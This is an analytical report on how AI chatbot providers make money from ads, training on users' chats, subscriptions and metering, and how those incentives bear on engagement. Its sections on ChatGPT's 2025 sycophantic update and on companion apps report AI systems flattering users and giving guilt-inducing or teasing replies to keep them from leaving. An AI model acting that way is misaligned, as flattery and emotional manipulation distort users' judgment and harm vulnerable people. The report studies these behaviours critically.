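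Google had more experience with advertising than either company but kept ads out of its Gemini app. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no current plans for ads there and that he was "a little bit surprised" OpenAI had moved so early. He argued that an assistant depends on personal trust in a way that search does not. The previous month, a Google advertising executive had denied a report that ads were coming to Gemini in 2026. Neither promised that Gemini would stay free of ads, and Google was already showing them in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results.

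A company doesn't have to put ads in its chatbot to cover the cost of free users if it has other income. Google, which also offers a free tier of Gemini, could draw on an advertising business of about $265 billion a year, most of which it had built before chatbots existed. OpenAI had no such income and had far more free users to support than Anthropic did.

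## Are users' conversations being turned into income?

OpenAI uses conversations to choose ads in ChatGPT but doesn't give advertisers the transcripts. A provider can also train new models on what people type, use it to target ads on its other products, or sell it. These uses make money in different ways, though people often call them all "selling data." Training brings in nothing directly, although a better model attracts and keeps customers. Advertisers pay more for targeted ads because they want to reach likely buyers. A sale would bring in cash immediately, but the provider would lose control of the data.

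### Training on what people type

The value of training data is hard to find in a company's accounts. Suppose OpenAI trains a slightly better model on its customers' conversations, and as a result 1% more of its 100 million subscribers stay for another month at $20. OpenAI would take in an extra $20 million that month and record it as ordinary subscription revenue. Conversations can also save a company the cost of buying text. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have already collected as much English text from the web as they can and now pay publishers and other owners for more.

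Until late summer 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on consumers' conversations only if they had explicitly agreed. It announced a new policy on August 28 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025). Users on the Free, Pro and Max plans had until October 8 to decide whether the company could train on their chats and Claude Code sessions. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic says this gives users a choice, while *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use the data unless people turn the setting off.

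Anthropic keeps new and resumed conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. When someone deletes a conversation, Anthropic leaves it out of future training. But if people change their minds about allowing training, their data stays in models that the company has already trained or started to train, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

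Anthropic can use the whole conversation, along with data from Claude for Chrome, which works inside the browser. It leaves out files in connected services such as Google Drive unless their contents have been copied into the chat. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also lists uses that don't depend on the setting. The company can train safety systems on conversations it flags for safety review. If someone rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic can keep the entire conversation for up to five years and train on it. The company says it first removes the link to the user's email address or other ID.

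OpenAI may likewise train on ChatGPT conversations and Codex tasks unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Codex has a separate setting for "full environments," which presumably means the files and tools around a task as well as the messages. Turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change that setting.

GitHub began training on Copilot customers' sessions on April 24, 2026, unless they opted out. It can collect their prompts, the code around the cursor, file names, the project's structure, and which suggestions they accepted or modified. When a developer uses Copilot on a private project, GitHub can train on the code that Copilot processes, but it doesn't train on private code that is merely stored on its site.

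GitHub also offered some evidence that training on this kind of data improves Copilot. It had trained on sessions from Microsoft employees for the previous year and found that developers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. It gave no figures, and sessions from Microsoft's professional engineers may be more useful for training than those of a typical customer.

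### What the privacy policies allow

King and colleagues at Stanford compared the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read 28 documents by hand, and a second team member checked each person's work. The policies dated from May 2025, but the researchers also took account of Anthropic's change in August.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.

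Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google normally kept Gemini chats for 18 months, but kept them for three years if its human reviewers had read them. These rules were hard to find. OpenAI, for example, spread its rules over at least six documents, so a customer who read only the main privacy policy would have missed some of them.

A privacy policy sets out what a company allows itself to do, but not how many conversations it trains on or how much they improve the model. King and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that training by default had become normal by 2025, but it can't show how much income resulted.

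### Chats that choose ads on Facebook

Meta uses conversations to support its existing advertising business. On December 16, 2025, it began using people's chats with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees posts about trails or ads for hiking boots. This lets Meta earn money from a chat without showing ads beside it.

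More than a billion people used Meta AI each month at the time. If their chats raised ad income by ten cents per user per month (a hypothetical figure), Meta would earn an extra $1.2 billion a year. The company gave no estimate of its own.

Meta confirmed that users couldn't opt out, as Hersey and Figueiredo (2025), in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*, reported. It did make several exceptions:

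- It left out the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea, at least at first.
- It doesn't use chats about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show people ads on those topics.
- It doesn't use chats on WhatsApp to personalize its other apps unless the person has linked the accounts.
- It excluded conversations from before December 16, according to Fortune (2025).

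Losses on heavy subscribers can't explain this change, because Meta didn't start testing AI subscriptions until May 2026 and the people whose chats it used weren't paying.

Meta chose a different approach for Muse, the personal assistant it released in September 2026. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that Muse has $20 and $100 plans for heavy users, but that Meta expects most use to be free. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would eventually profit by "taking a small fee from transactions." Meta trains its models on Muse conversations by default, but users can turn this off.

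Muse also collects far more personal information than an ordinary chatbot. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions that have Muse update its profiles every hour, including profiles of people the user has only mentioned. Muse records what kind of prompting works on each user, such as "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM," an example from the instructions. Meta told TIME that it doesn't share the data with its advertising system. It does use lessons from these interactions to improve Muse, after removing names and other identifying details.

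A company that earns a fee on purchases has good reason to learn what persuades people to buy, even if it never shows them an ad. If Muse handled $300 of someone's shopping a month and Meta took 1%, Meta would earn $3 a month, about 13 times what ChatGPT's ads brought in per free user at their December pace. The $300 and the 1% are invented, and people may not let an assistant do that much of their shopping.

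### Selling conversations

There is no documented sale of users' conversations by the main providers. King and colleagues looked for sales of data to third parties in the six developers' policies and reported no case of a developer selling users' chats. California law requires companies to disclose in their privacy policies what personal information they sell, so this is some evidence that the developers don't sell chats, although a company could have hidden a sale. Anthropic says that it doesn't sell users' data, and it repeated this in July 2026 in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

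AI companies also have a commercial reason not to sell users' conversations. A lab that sold its customers' coding sessions would help its rivals train better coding agents. GitHub allows itself to share Copilot data with Microsoft and other companies in the same group, but not with outside AI model developers.

Other people can read users' conversations even if nobody sells them. Google and OpenAI both warn that human reviewers may see some chats. King and colleagues also cite a Business Insider investigation in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats. OpenAI once let search engines list chats that users had shared by link, but removed the feature after a public backlash. None of this appears to have earned the companies money, but people still had reason to object.

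### Does paying buy privacy?

The table shows whether each provider trains on conversations by default. The Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rows come from King and colleagues and describe practices in May 2025, while the other rows come from the companies' more recent terms.

| Product | Free | Paid personal plan | Business plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |
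| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |
| Gemini, 2025 | Yes | Not studied separately | Usually no |
| Microsoft Copilot, 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not studied separately | Usually no |

At Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, the data-sharing default depends on whether the customer is a business. Paying for a personal plan doesn't change it. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable* confirms that Plus and Pro subscribers start with data sharing turned on, like free users. A company that pays $25 a month for a ChatGPT Business seat gets more privacy by default than a person who pays $200 a month for Pro. At GitHub, an individual on the $39 Pro+ plan has to opt out, but someone on a $19 Business seat doesn't.

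heise's *Only with opt-out* reports that GitHub included paying Copilot Pro subscribers by default but excluded students and teachers who get Copilot Pro free, so in this case users who pay nothing get more protection than those who pay.

King and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system that gives businesses more privacy than the public. Businesses have bargaining power. If a service trains on a bank's code, the bank's lawyers can refuse to let employees use it, and the provider would lose thousands of paid accounts. A single subscriber who objects can only turn off a setting or cancel.

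Most people leave such settings alone, so the default probably matters more than the option to change it. OpenAI calls its setting "Improve the model for everyone," a name that King and colleagues criticize for making people feel guilty about refusing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish the share of subscribers who opt out.

OpenAI doesn't show ads to Plus and Pro subscribers, but it gives them the same training defaults as free users. If OpenAI used training mainly to make up for users who pay nothing, it could have exempted everyone who pays.

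### Do heavy users pay with their sessions?

A provider that loses money on a heavy user may get valuable training data in return. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a newsletter post, explains that a coding agent's transcript can include the user's prompts, the files the agent read and the tests it ran. It can show a whole job, including mistakes and how someone fixed them. For much of this data, the test results and the developer's decision to keep or discard the new code also indicate how good the work was.

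Anthropic clearly wants this kind of data. Its 2025 announcement mentioned coding first among the skills that users' data would help improve, and specifically included Claude Code sessions.

Assuming a 75% margin on API prices, a subscriber who used the full allowance of Claude's $200 plan in June 2026 cost Anthropic $2,000, leaving a shortfall of $1,800. The allowance covered about 2,500 of the 50-step coding jobs described earlier, so Anthropic would have broken even if each job's transcript had been worth 72 cents to it.

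Some transcripts must be worth much more than that. If an experienced developer spends an hour explaining why an agent's design won't work, Anthropic gets advice it would otherwise have to hire an engineer to provide. But using the full allowance would take more than 80 jobs a day, and nobody can give that many jobs so much attention. Most would run unattended, and an agent that retries the same failing test all night produces many tokens but little new information. A moderate user who checks every change may provide better data at a fraction of the cost.

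OpenAI offers developers on its API free use in exchange for data, but it doesn't offer this to subscribers. It normally doesn't train on API traffic, but *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes free daily tokens for some organizations that agree to share theirs. Those in higher usage tiers can get up to one million tokens a day on larger models and up to ten million on smaller ones. OpenAI also runs up to seven evaluations a week for free when customers share them, and it charges less for using some models that customers have trained with shared data.

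OpenAI's billing screens call the free tokens a "data sharing incentive tier," so there is little doubt that they are meant to encourage customers to share data. OpenAI started the program in December 2024 and planned to end it the following April, but later extended it, according to its *Good News! Extended*. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its o1 model, so a customer who used a million free tokens every day would have saved $450 a month. At a 75% margin, supplying those tokens would have cost OpenAI about $112.

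This is the best available evidence that a major provider will give away computing in exchange for data. It also suggests that OpenAI wants only a limited amount of data from each customer. A 50-step coding job involves about three million tokens, mostly text that the agent rereads at each step. If that text counts toward the quota, a customer would run out of free tokens on the larger models after 16 steps. OpenAI may also run the program partly to attract developers, in which case even the $112 overstates what it would pay for the data alone.

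If providers were accepting losses on subscribers to get their data, they would probably offer less to those who refuse to share it. GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI haven't done this to people who opt out of training. GitHub promises them all of Copilot's AI features, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a smaller allowance. Companies have penalized other kinds of refusal. OpenAI gives free users fewer messages if they turn off ads, and AT&T charged households $29 a month to avoid tracking.

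Anthropic has also turned down data from its heaviest users. Its weekly limits were due to take effect on August 28, 2025, the same day it announced that it wanted to train on subscribers' coding sessions. The following April, it stopped letting subscribers run outside agents on their flat-rate plans, even though it could probably have trained on many of those sessions. Anthropic apparently valued the computing capacity more than the extra data.

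Training data from heavy users may still offset some of the money the provider loses on them. The provider needs examples of long, difficult jobs, and people with simple requests, such as recipes, supply few of those. But every token a subscriber uses adds to the loss, however little the provider learns from it. Past a certain amount of use, the provider is probably paying for data similar to what it already has.

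### Why the companies wanted the data

Anthropic said the data collected under its new terms would make Claude better at tasks such as coding and improve the systems that detect scams and abuse. It also said those systems would flag fewer harmless conversations by mistake. That makes the safety explanation more plausible, because training a system to recognize harmless use takes many ordinary examples. But safety doesn't explain the whole change, since Anthropic openly wanted the sessions to train more capable models too.

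GitHub said its change followed "established industry practices," and King and colleagues' findings support this. By May 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already trained on chats by default, and Anthropic was the exception. Google and Meta had huge advertising profits, so they hardly needed the data to cover losses on AI subscriptions, but they did need to keep up with each other's models. That competition seems to better explain why companies with such different finances adopted nearly the same policy.

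Anthropic changed its data terms as it introduced weekly limits, and GitHub began training on customers' sessions about five weeks before it switched to credits. This timing could suggest a connection with heavy users. A simpler explanation for both changes is that developers gave coding agents longer jobs, so each session cost more to serve and also contained more that a lab could learn from.

GitHub's credits now make heavy users pay for what they use, so it is especially unlikely that GitHub wanted the data to cover its losses. GitHub wrote that the future of AI-assisted development "depends on real-world interaction data," and it didn't present training on users' sessions as a temporary measure. It also planned to start using its own employees' sessions.

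## Does the way users pay change how hard a chatbot tries to hold them?

A company that wants to show people ads, or train on what they type, needs them to keep coming back, so it may build a chatbot that holds their attention. This is the last response that the claim about heavy users predicts. Whether longer conversations make the company money depends on how it gets paid.

### What one more message is worth

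Suppose a message costs the provider c to answer. In the table, p is the price the user pays for that message, a is the ad income from it, and r is how much it changes the provider's expected profit from future renewals.

| How the user pays | Provider's gain from one more message |
|---|---|
| Metered billing | p − c |
| By seeing ads | a − c |
| Flat monthly fee | r − c |

A short question costs the user about 1.35 cents at Sonnet's API prices. With a 75% margin, answering it costs the provider about a third of a cent, so a provider that charges by usage makes about one cent on each additional question.

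The ad income varies much more. At the early American price of six cents per view, one ad would pay for about 18 short questions. On average, OpenAI earns far less. Even at its December pace, ads brought in about 23 cents a month per free user, while each cost an estimated 27 cents. If income and cost both rise in proportion to use, OpenAI still loses a little on each extra message from the average free user and gains only from people whom advertisers pay more to reach. At its 2030 target, ads would bring in about 28 times what free users now cost, and OpenAI would profit from extra messages from almost any of them.

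The expression a − c doesn't account for users who leave because of ads, as some do in Zhang and colleagues' model. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) also links intrusive ads to negative feelings about the service and less engagement. A provider that relies on ads may therefore have to limit them or make the rest of the product harder to stop using.

### Why a flat fee favors renewal over use

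A flat-fee provider earns nothing directly from another message and gains only if the message makes the subscriber more likely to stay. The next table shows five hypothetical subscribers on a $20 plan. As before, someone with a 5% chance of leaving each month stays for 20 months on average.

| Subscriber | Monthly cost | Chance of leaving each month | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries it and loses interest | $1 | 20% | $95 |
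| Rarely uses it but keeps paying | $1 | 5% | $380 |
| Chats most days | $3 | 5% | $340 |
| Chats all day | $12 | 4% | $200 |
| Runs agents | $40 | 2% | −$1,000 |

Under a flat rate, the most profitable customers keep paying but hardly use the product, like the gym members described earlier, while the provider loses more money on heavy users the longer they stay. A company can't recover those losses by getting the same people to use more, which is evidence against the simple claim that losses on heavy users lead to engagement optimization. The earlier flat-rate services tried to reduce use instead. AOL disconnected idle members, and AT&T slowed down its heaviest data users.

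A flat-fee provider still has some reason to encourage use, because most people won't renew a subscription they no longer use. A subscriber who chats most days is worth $340 to the provider if they renew. Answering a short question costs the provider a third of a cent, so it pays for itself if it raises the chance of renewal by one in 100,000. A 50-step coding job costs 80 cents, so it would have to raise that chance by about one in 425.

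A subscription gives the provider good reason to bring a casual chat user back, but much less reason to encourage agents to run overnight. Once a subscriber is certain to renew, each additional message costs the provider money without bringing in any more. A user who sees ads can bring in more money with every answer, however committed they already are.

### What metering encourages

When GitHub began charging for Copilot by the token, it no longer had to discourage heavy use. But metering is also flawed, because a provider can sell more tokens without the customer asking for more. Reasoning models generate many tokens that customers pay for but never see.

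Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compared metered billing with a fixed price per task. They studied a service that makes one or more hidden attempts at a programming problem, checks them, and delivers the first that passes. They ran five setups of AI models on 106 problems, with one attempt and then with eight. For the three setups with published prices, making eight attempts multiplied the metered bill by 7.7 to 8.7, but the cost of running the models by only 1.3 to 2.0 when the service handled one problem at a time. The running cost rose less because the chips generate the eight attempts together, which is much cheaper than generating them separately.

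Suppose one attempt costs the provider one cent and sells for two, while eight attempts cost two cents and sell for 16. Under metered billing, making eight attempts instead of one raises the provider's profit from one cent to 14. If the provider charges a fixed nine cents, the average of the two bills, making eight attempts lowers its profit from eight cents to seven, so it would rather stop after one.

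Feng and Stiller's own calculations gave much the same result for two of the three setups when an AI company and its cloud supplier split revenue equally. These are predictions from measured costs, and nobody observed a company changing the number of attempts because of how it billed.

The extra attempts may be worthwhile. In one run, eight attempts produced 19 more correct answers than one did, but also eight more wrong ones. If a wrong answer costs the customer $1 and waiting costs nothing, the extra attempts are worthwhile when a correct answer is worth at least 52 cents. If an hour of waiting costs the customer $20, a correct answer has to be worth about $60. A fixed price can therefore be worse for customers with valuable problems and time to spare, because the provider saves money by giving up early. A flat subscription gives the provider the same incentive to let the model think less.

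A dishonest provider could also charge for tokens that it never generated. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for auditing token counts. Under the most permissive one, a provider could overstate hidden reasoning tokens by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would raise a correct charge of $100 to about $1,569. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that providers can also overstate the tokens in text that customers can read, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. It proposes charging by the character instead. Neither study shows that any provider has overcharged customers in these ways.

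Metering gives a company a reason to sell more computing, which may require little extra attention from users. A developer whose agent makes eight attempts instead of one gets a bigger bill but doesn't spend longer at the screen.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

In April 2025, ten months before ChatGPT carried ads, OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

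OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those answers with several reward signals, and adjusting the models to produce more high-scoring answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

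Before the release, a small group of ordinary users tried the update and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. It went with the users' reaction, finished releasing the update on April 25, and began to withdraw it three days later.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that people in the trial had been more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure within the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the update pushed too hard to keep conversations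 going.

Altman described the last couple of updates as "too sycophant-y," so going back to the March version didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many people would have been safe with a less agreeable chatbot.

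OpenAI earned no ad money from any of this. Most of the people who came back more often were not paying, and they used its computing power. OpenAI stood to gain more users, some of whom might subscribe, and growth it could show investors. The pressure continued after it released GPT-5, a less flattering model, that August. In October, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI announced its first ads about three months later, so it may already have had an advertising business in mind.

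Flattery appeals to people even when no company is measuring their return visits. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set some chatbots to side with the user and others not to.

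People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again, though the study didn't track whether they did. But any provider that wants people to come back, whether to renew a subscription or to see ads, has a reason to give them agreeable answers.

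### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps sell friendship, romance or support from an AI character, so they have more to gain from emotional appeals than a coding tool does. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a character before saying goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two people then judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

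The apps earned their money in different ways at the time:

| App | Showed ads | Sold paid extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

Six apps are too few to separate the effect of ads from the apps' other differences. The three with ads averaged 43%, compared with 29% for the two that sold extras but had no ads, yet Chai had ads and the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Flourish differs from the others in more than its income, since it is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

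It's also unclear how much of this behavior the companies intended. Character.ai offers millions of characters created by its users, some of whom presumably wanted a clingy one. A model trained on novels and films could also produce "Please don't leave" without anyone at the company asking for it. Still, the companies could have trained their models not to do this, and Flourish's result shows that a companion can say goodbye without it.

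De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 Americans talk with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and send a farewell, and randomly assigned each person one of six replies. After a polite goodbye from the chatbot, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the polite goodbye did.

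People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, while the needier and more forceful messages made some people angry enough to argue. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. An app funded by ads could sell space beside each extra message. An app that charges a flat fee would spend about a cent on the extra messages, at the cost used above, and might lose a subscriber worth hundreds of dollars. An app that sells paid extras falls somewhere in between, because a longer conversation gives it more chances to sell something.

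Replika and Character.ai used these tactics without ads, so the flat-fee argument doesn't describe every subscription business. They may have cared more about the next purchase than about renewals a year away. Or they may have measured how long people stayed and never connected it with who canceled later.

### Do the people who chat most suffer for it?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day.

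People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so people might have chatted more because they were lonely, rather than become lonely by chatting. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had caused the fall.

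The effect of the voice is better evidence, because the researchers did assign that at random. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. After adjusting for time spent, people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those who typed. A product that holds people longer isn't always worse for them per minute of use, although the advantages of voice faded among those who used it most.

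*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who used an AI companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the group without these sessions, so the chatbot doesn't explain all of the improvement. The finding is compatible with the OpenAI trial, since talking to a chatbot can make someone feel better that day and still replace a friendship over several months.

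The person who used ChatGPT most in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day. If that person typed one short question every minute, a month's use would cost the provider about $2.80 at the margin assumed above. A free user who did this would cost roughly ten times the average, but a $20 subscriber would still be very profitable. So the people most at risk from long conversations are mostly not the heavy users whose agents cause losses, and a provider can cap those agents without helping people who spend hours talking to a chatbot.

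### What social media adds

Social media companies have tested engagement more thoroughly than chatbot companies have, and most of them make their money from advertising. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking system, which predicted what the user would reply to, share or linger over. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets without knowing the order in which Twitter would have shown them.

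The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side. They left readers feeling worse about that side. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they liked the political ones less. Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the ranking held their attention partly with political posts they said they didn't want.

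This is good evidence of what happens when a company selects for engagement, but weaker evidence about ads, because both sets of tweets came from the same ad-funded site and a subscription service could use the same ranking. It is also uncertain whether the harm lasts. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Instagram that changed how people's feeds were ranked for up to three months and found no significant effect on political hostility.

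People may also use a product more than they would like. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied this in *Digital Addiction* (2022) by paying some Americans to cut their phone use and giving others a tool to limit it. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. Sites that sell ads profit from this extra use, and a chatbot with ads could too, whereas gyms profit when members lack the self-control to turn up.

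### Growth or advertising?

OpenAI's public statements distinguish between long visits and frequent ones. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said that it watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, and that people who found ChatGPT useful would subscribe "for the long haul." That is close to what one would expect from a company selling renewals. On the same day, OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

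OpenAI made a firmer promise when it announced ads. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The promise doesn't cover the number of visits. Since the ads appear below answers, OpenAI can earn more when people visit more often, even if no visit gets longer. The goal of 5% more daily users would have been compatible with this promise.

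Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads would give a company a reason to maximize how much time people spend and how often they return, even if the ads never influenced the answers. The reasoning about time is sound and follows from a − c. But Anthropic also needs people to return because it sells subscriptions, and it published the argument while competing with OpenAI for users.

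Advertising can also improve what free users get. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a provider that sets its prices, ads and quality of service together, where quality can include a larger usage allowance. The model assumes that better service makes ads more valuable. Under that assumption, a provider may offer useful service to people who would get none if it sold only subscriptions. OpenAI's decision in August to lift the cap on free text chats fits this result, because free messages, which used to only cost the company money, could now earn ad revenue. OpenAI may also have lifted the cap to keep up with competitors.

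Comparing the same model on plans with and without ads could show whether OpenAI prolongs conversations to sell ads or to grow. If the purpose were to sell ads, ChatGPT on the free and Go plans should end more of its answers with invitations to continue than ChatGPT on Plus, and the difference should have appeared after February 2026. If the purpose were growth, OpenAI would have a reason to prolong conversations on every plan, especially with people who hadn't yet formed a habit of using ChatGPT. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

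The closest available evidence compares models instead. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, which they took or adapted from real conversations. They checked the replies against nine rules, including ones against flattery, posing as a substitute for human company, and using hooks to extend a conversation. These three recent models had the following results across all nine rules:

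| Model, September 2026 | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |

Anthropic carries no ads, yet its model broke the rules more often than OpenAI's. OpenAI also improved on the 27.2% failure rate of GPT-5.5, released in April, while its ad business grew. By this measure, there is so far no sign that ads have made OpenAI's models try harder to hold users.

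The measure has some gaps. Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led older models to break a rule, so the percentages don't describe ordinary conversations. A model could do well overall and still use more hooks, because only one of the nine rules covers hooks. Failure rates rose when the researchers tested some of the models on longer conversations, reaching 24.0% for GPT-6 Astra. They judged only the replies, not notifications or other features outside the text that could draw people back.

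Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hook. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) lists endless topics and the ability to hold several chats at once among the features that draw people into long sessions, but these features also make chatbots useful. Follow-up questions are also hard to classify. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how GPT-4.1, Replika and Character.ai respond to vulnerable people and found that GPT-4.1's follow-up questions became less frequent over four weeks. A company trying to prolong conversations would presumably want more, but the study treats the decline as a problem because a good question can help someone think instead of brooding.

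## What can stop a provider from changing the terms?

OpenAI is no longer reluctant to carry ads, and Anthropic no longer requires consumers to opt in before it trains on their chats. No court or regulator appears to have found either change unlawful. Promises, laws and competitors all limit what a provider can do, but the strength of those limits differs for advertising, data use and engagement optimization.

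| Restraint | Advertising | Data use | Engagement optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Until the company changes its mind | Strongest for data it already has | Hard to check |
| US federal law | Misleading ads or claims | Secret or retroactive changes | Misleading claims, serious harm |
| State law | Utah, for mental health chatbots | Mostly sale and sharing | Reminders during long sessions |
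| European law | Personalized ads | Consent or a right to object | Harmful manipulation |
| Competition | Where rivals have no ads | Weak, because rivals have similar terms | Weak, and may reward it |

### What a promise is worth

Anthropic calls its decision to keep ads out of Claude "a choice with tradeoffs" and accepts that other AI companies might reasonably decide differently. It hasn't ruled out adding ads later, but says it will explain its reasons if it revisits the decision.

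How far a promise binds a company depends on its wording. OpenAI's statement that it does not optimize for time spent describes what it does now, so it would be misleading if it were false. A promise about the future is weaker, because a company that meant it at the time can usually change its policy later if it tells people. OpenAI's promise to always offer an ad-free paid plan also doesn't mention a price, so OpenAI could keep it even if the only ad-free plan cost $500.

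Contracts give users little more protection. In its 2024 terms of use, OpenAI promised at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users, who could then accept the new terms or stop using the service. The judge in the lawsuit over Claude's usage limits similarly rejected the claim that tightening the limits was unfair, though he let claims about misleading advertising proceed.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Paying $200 a month for a subscription doesn't give a customer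 the right to sue.

The duty is also broad enough to allow advertising. OpenAI's main business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and began showing ads the following February. Its directors could argue that free access for a billion people benefits the public.

Anthropic's voting rules may protect its ad policy better than its legal purpose does. A trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Rijo points out that Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, own stakes in Anthropic, but its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Outside investors would find it hard to force Anthropic to sell ads, though the founders remain free to do so.

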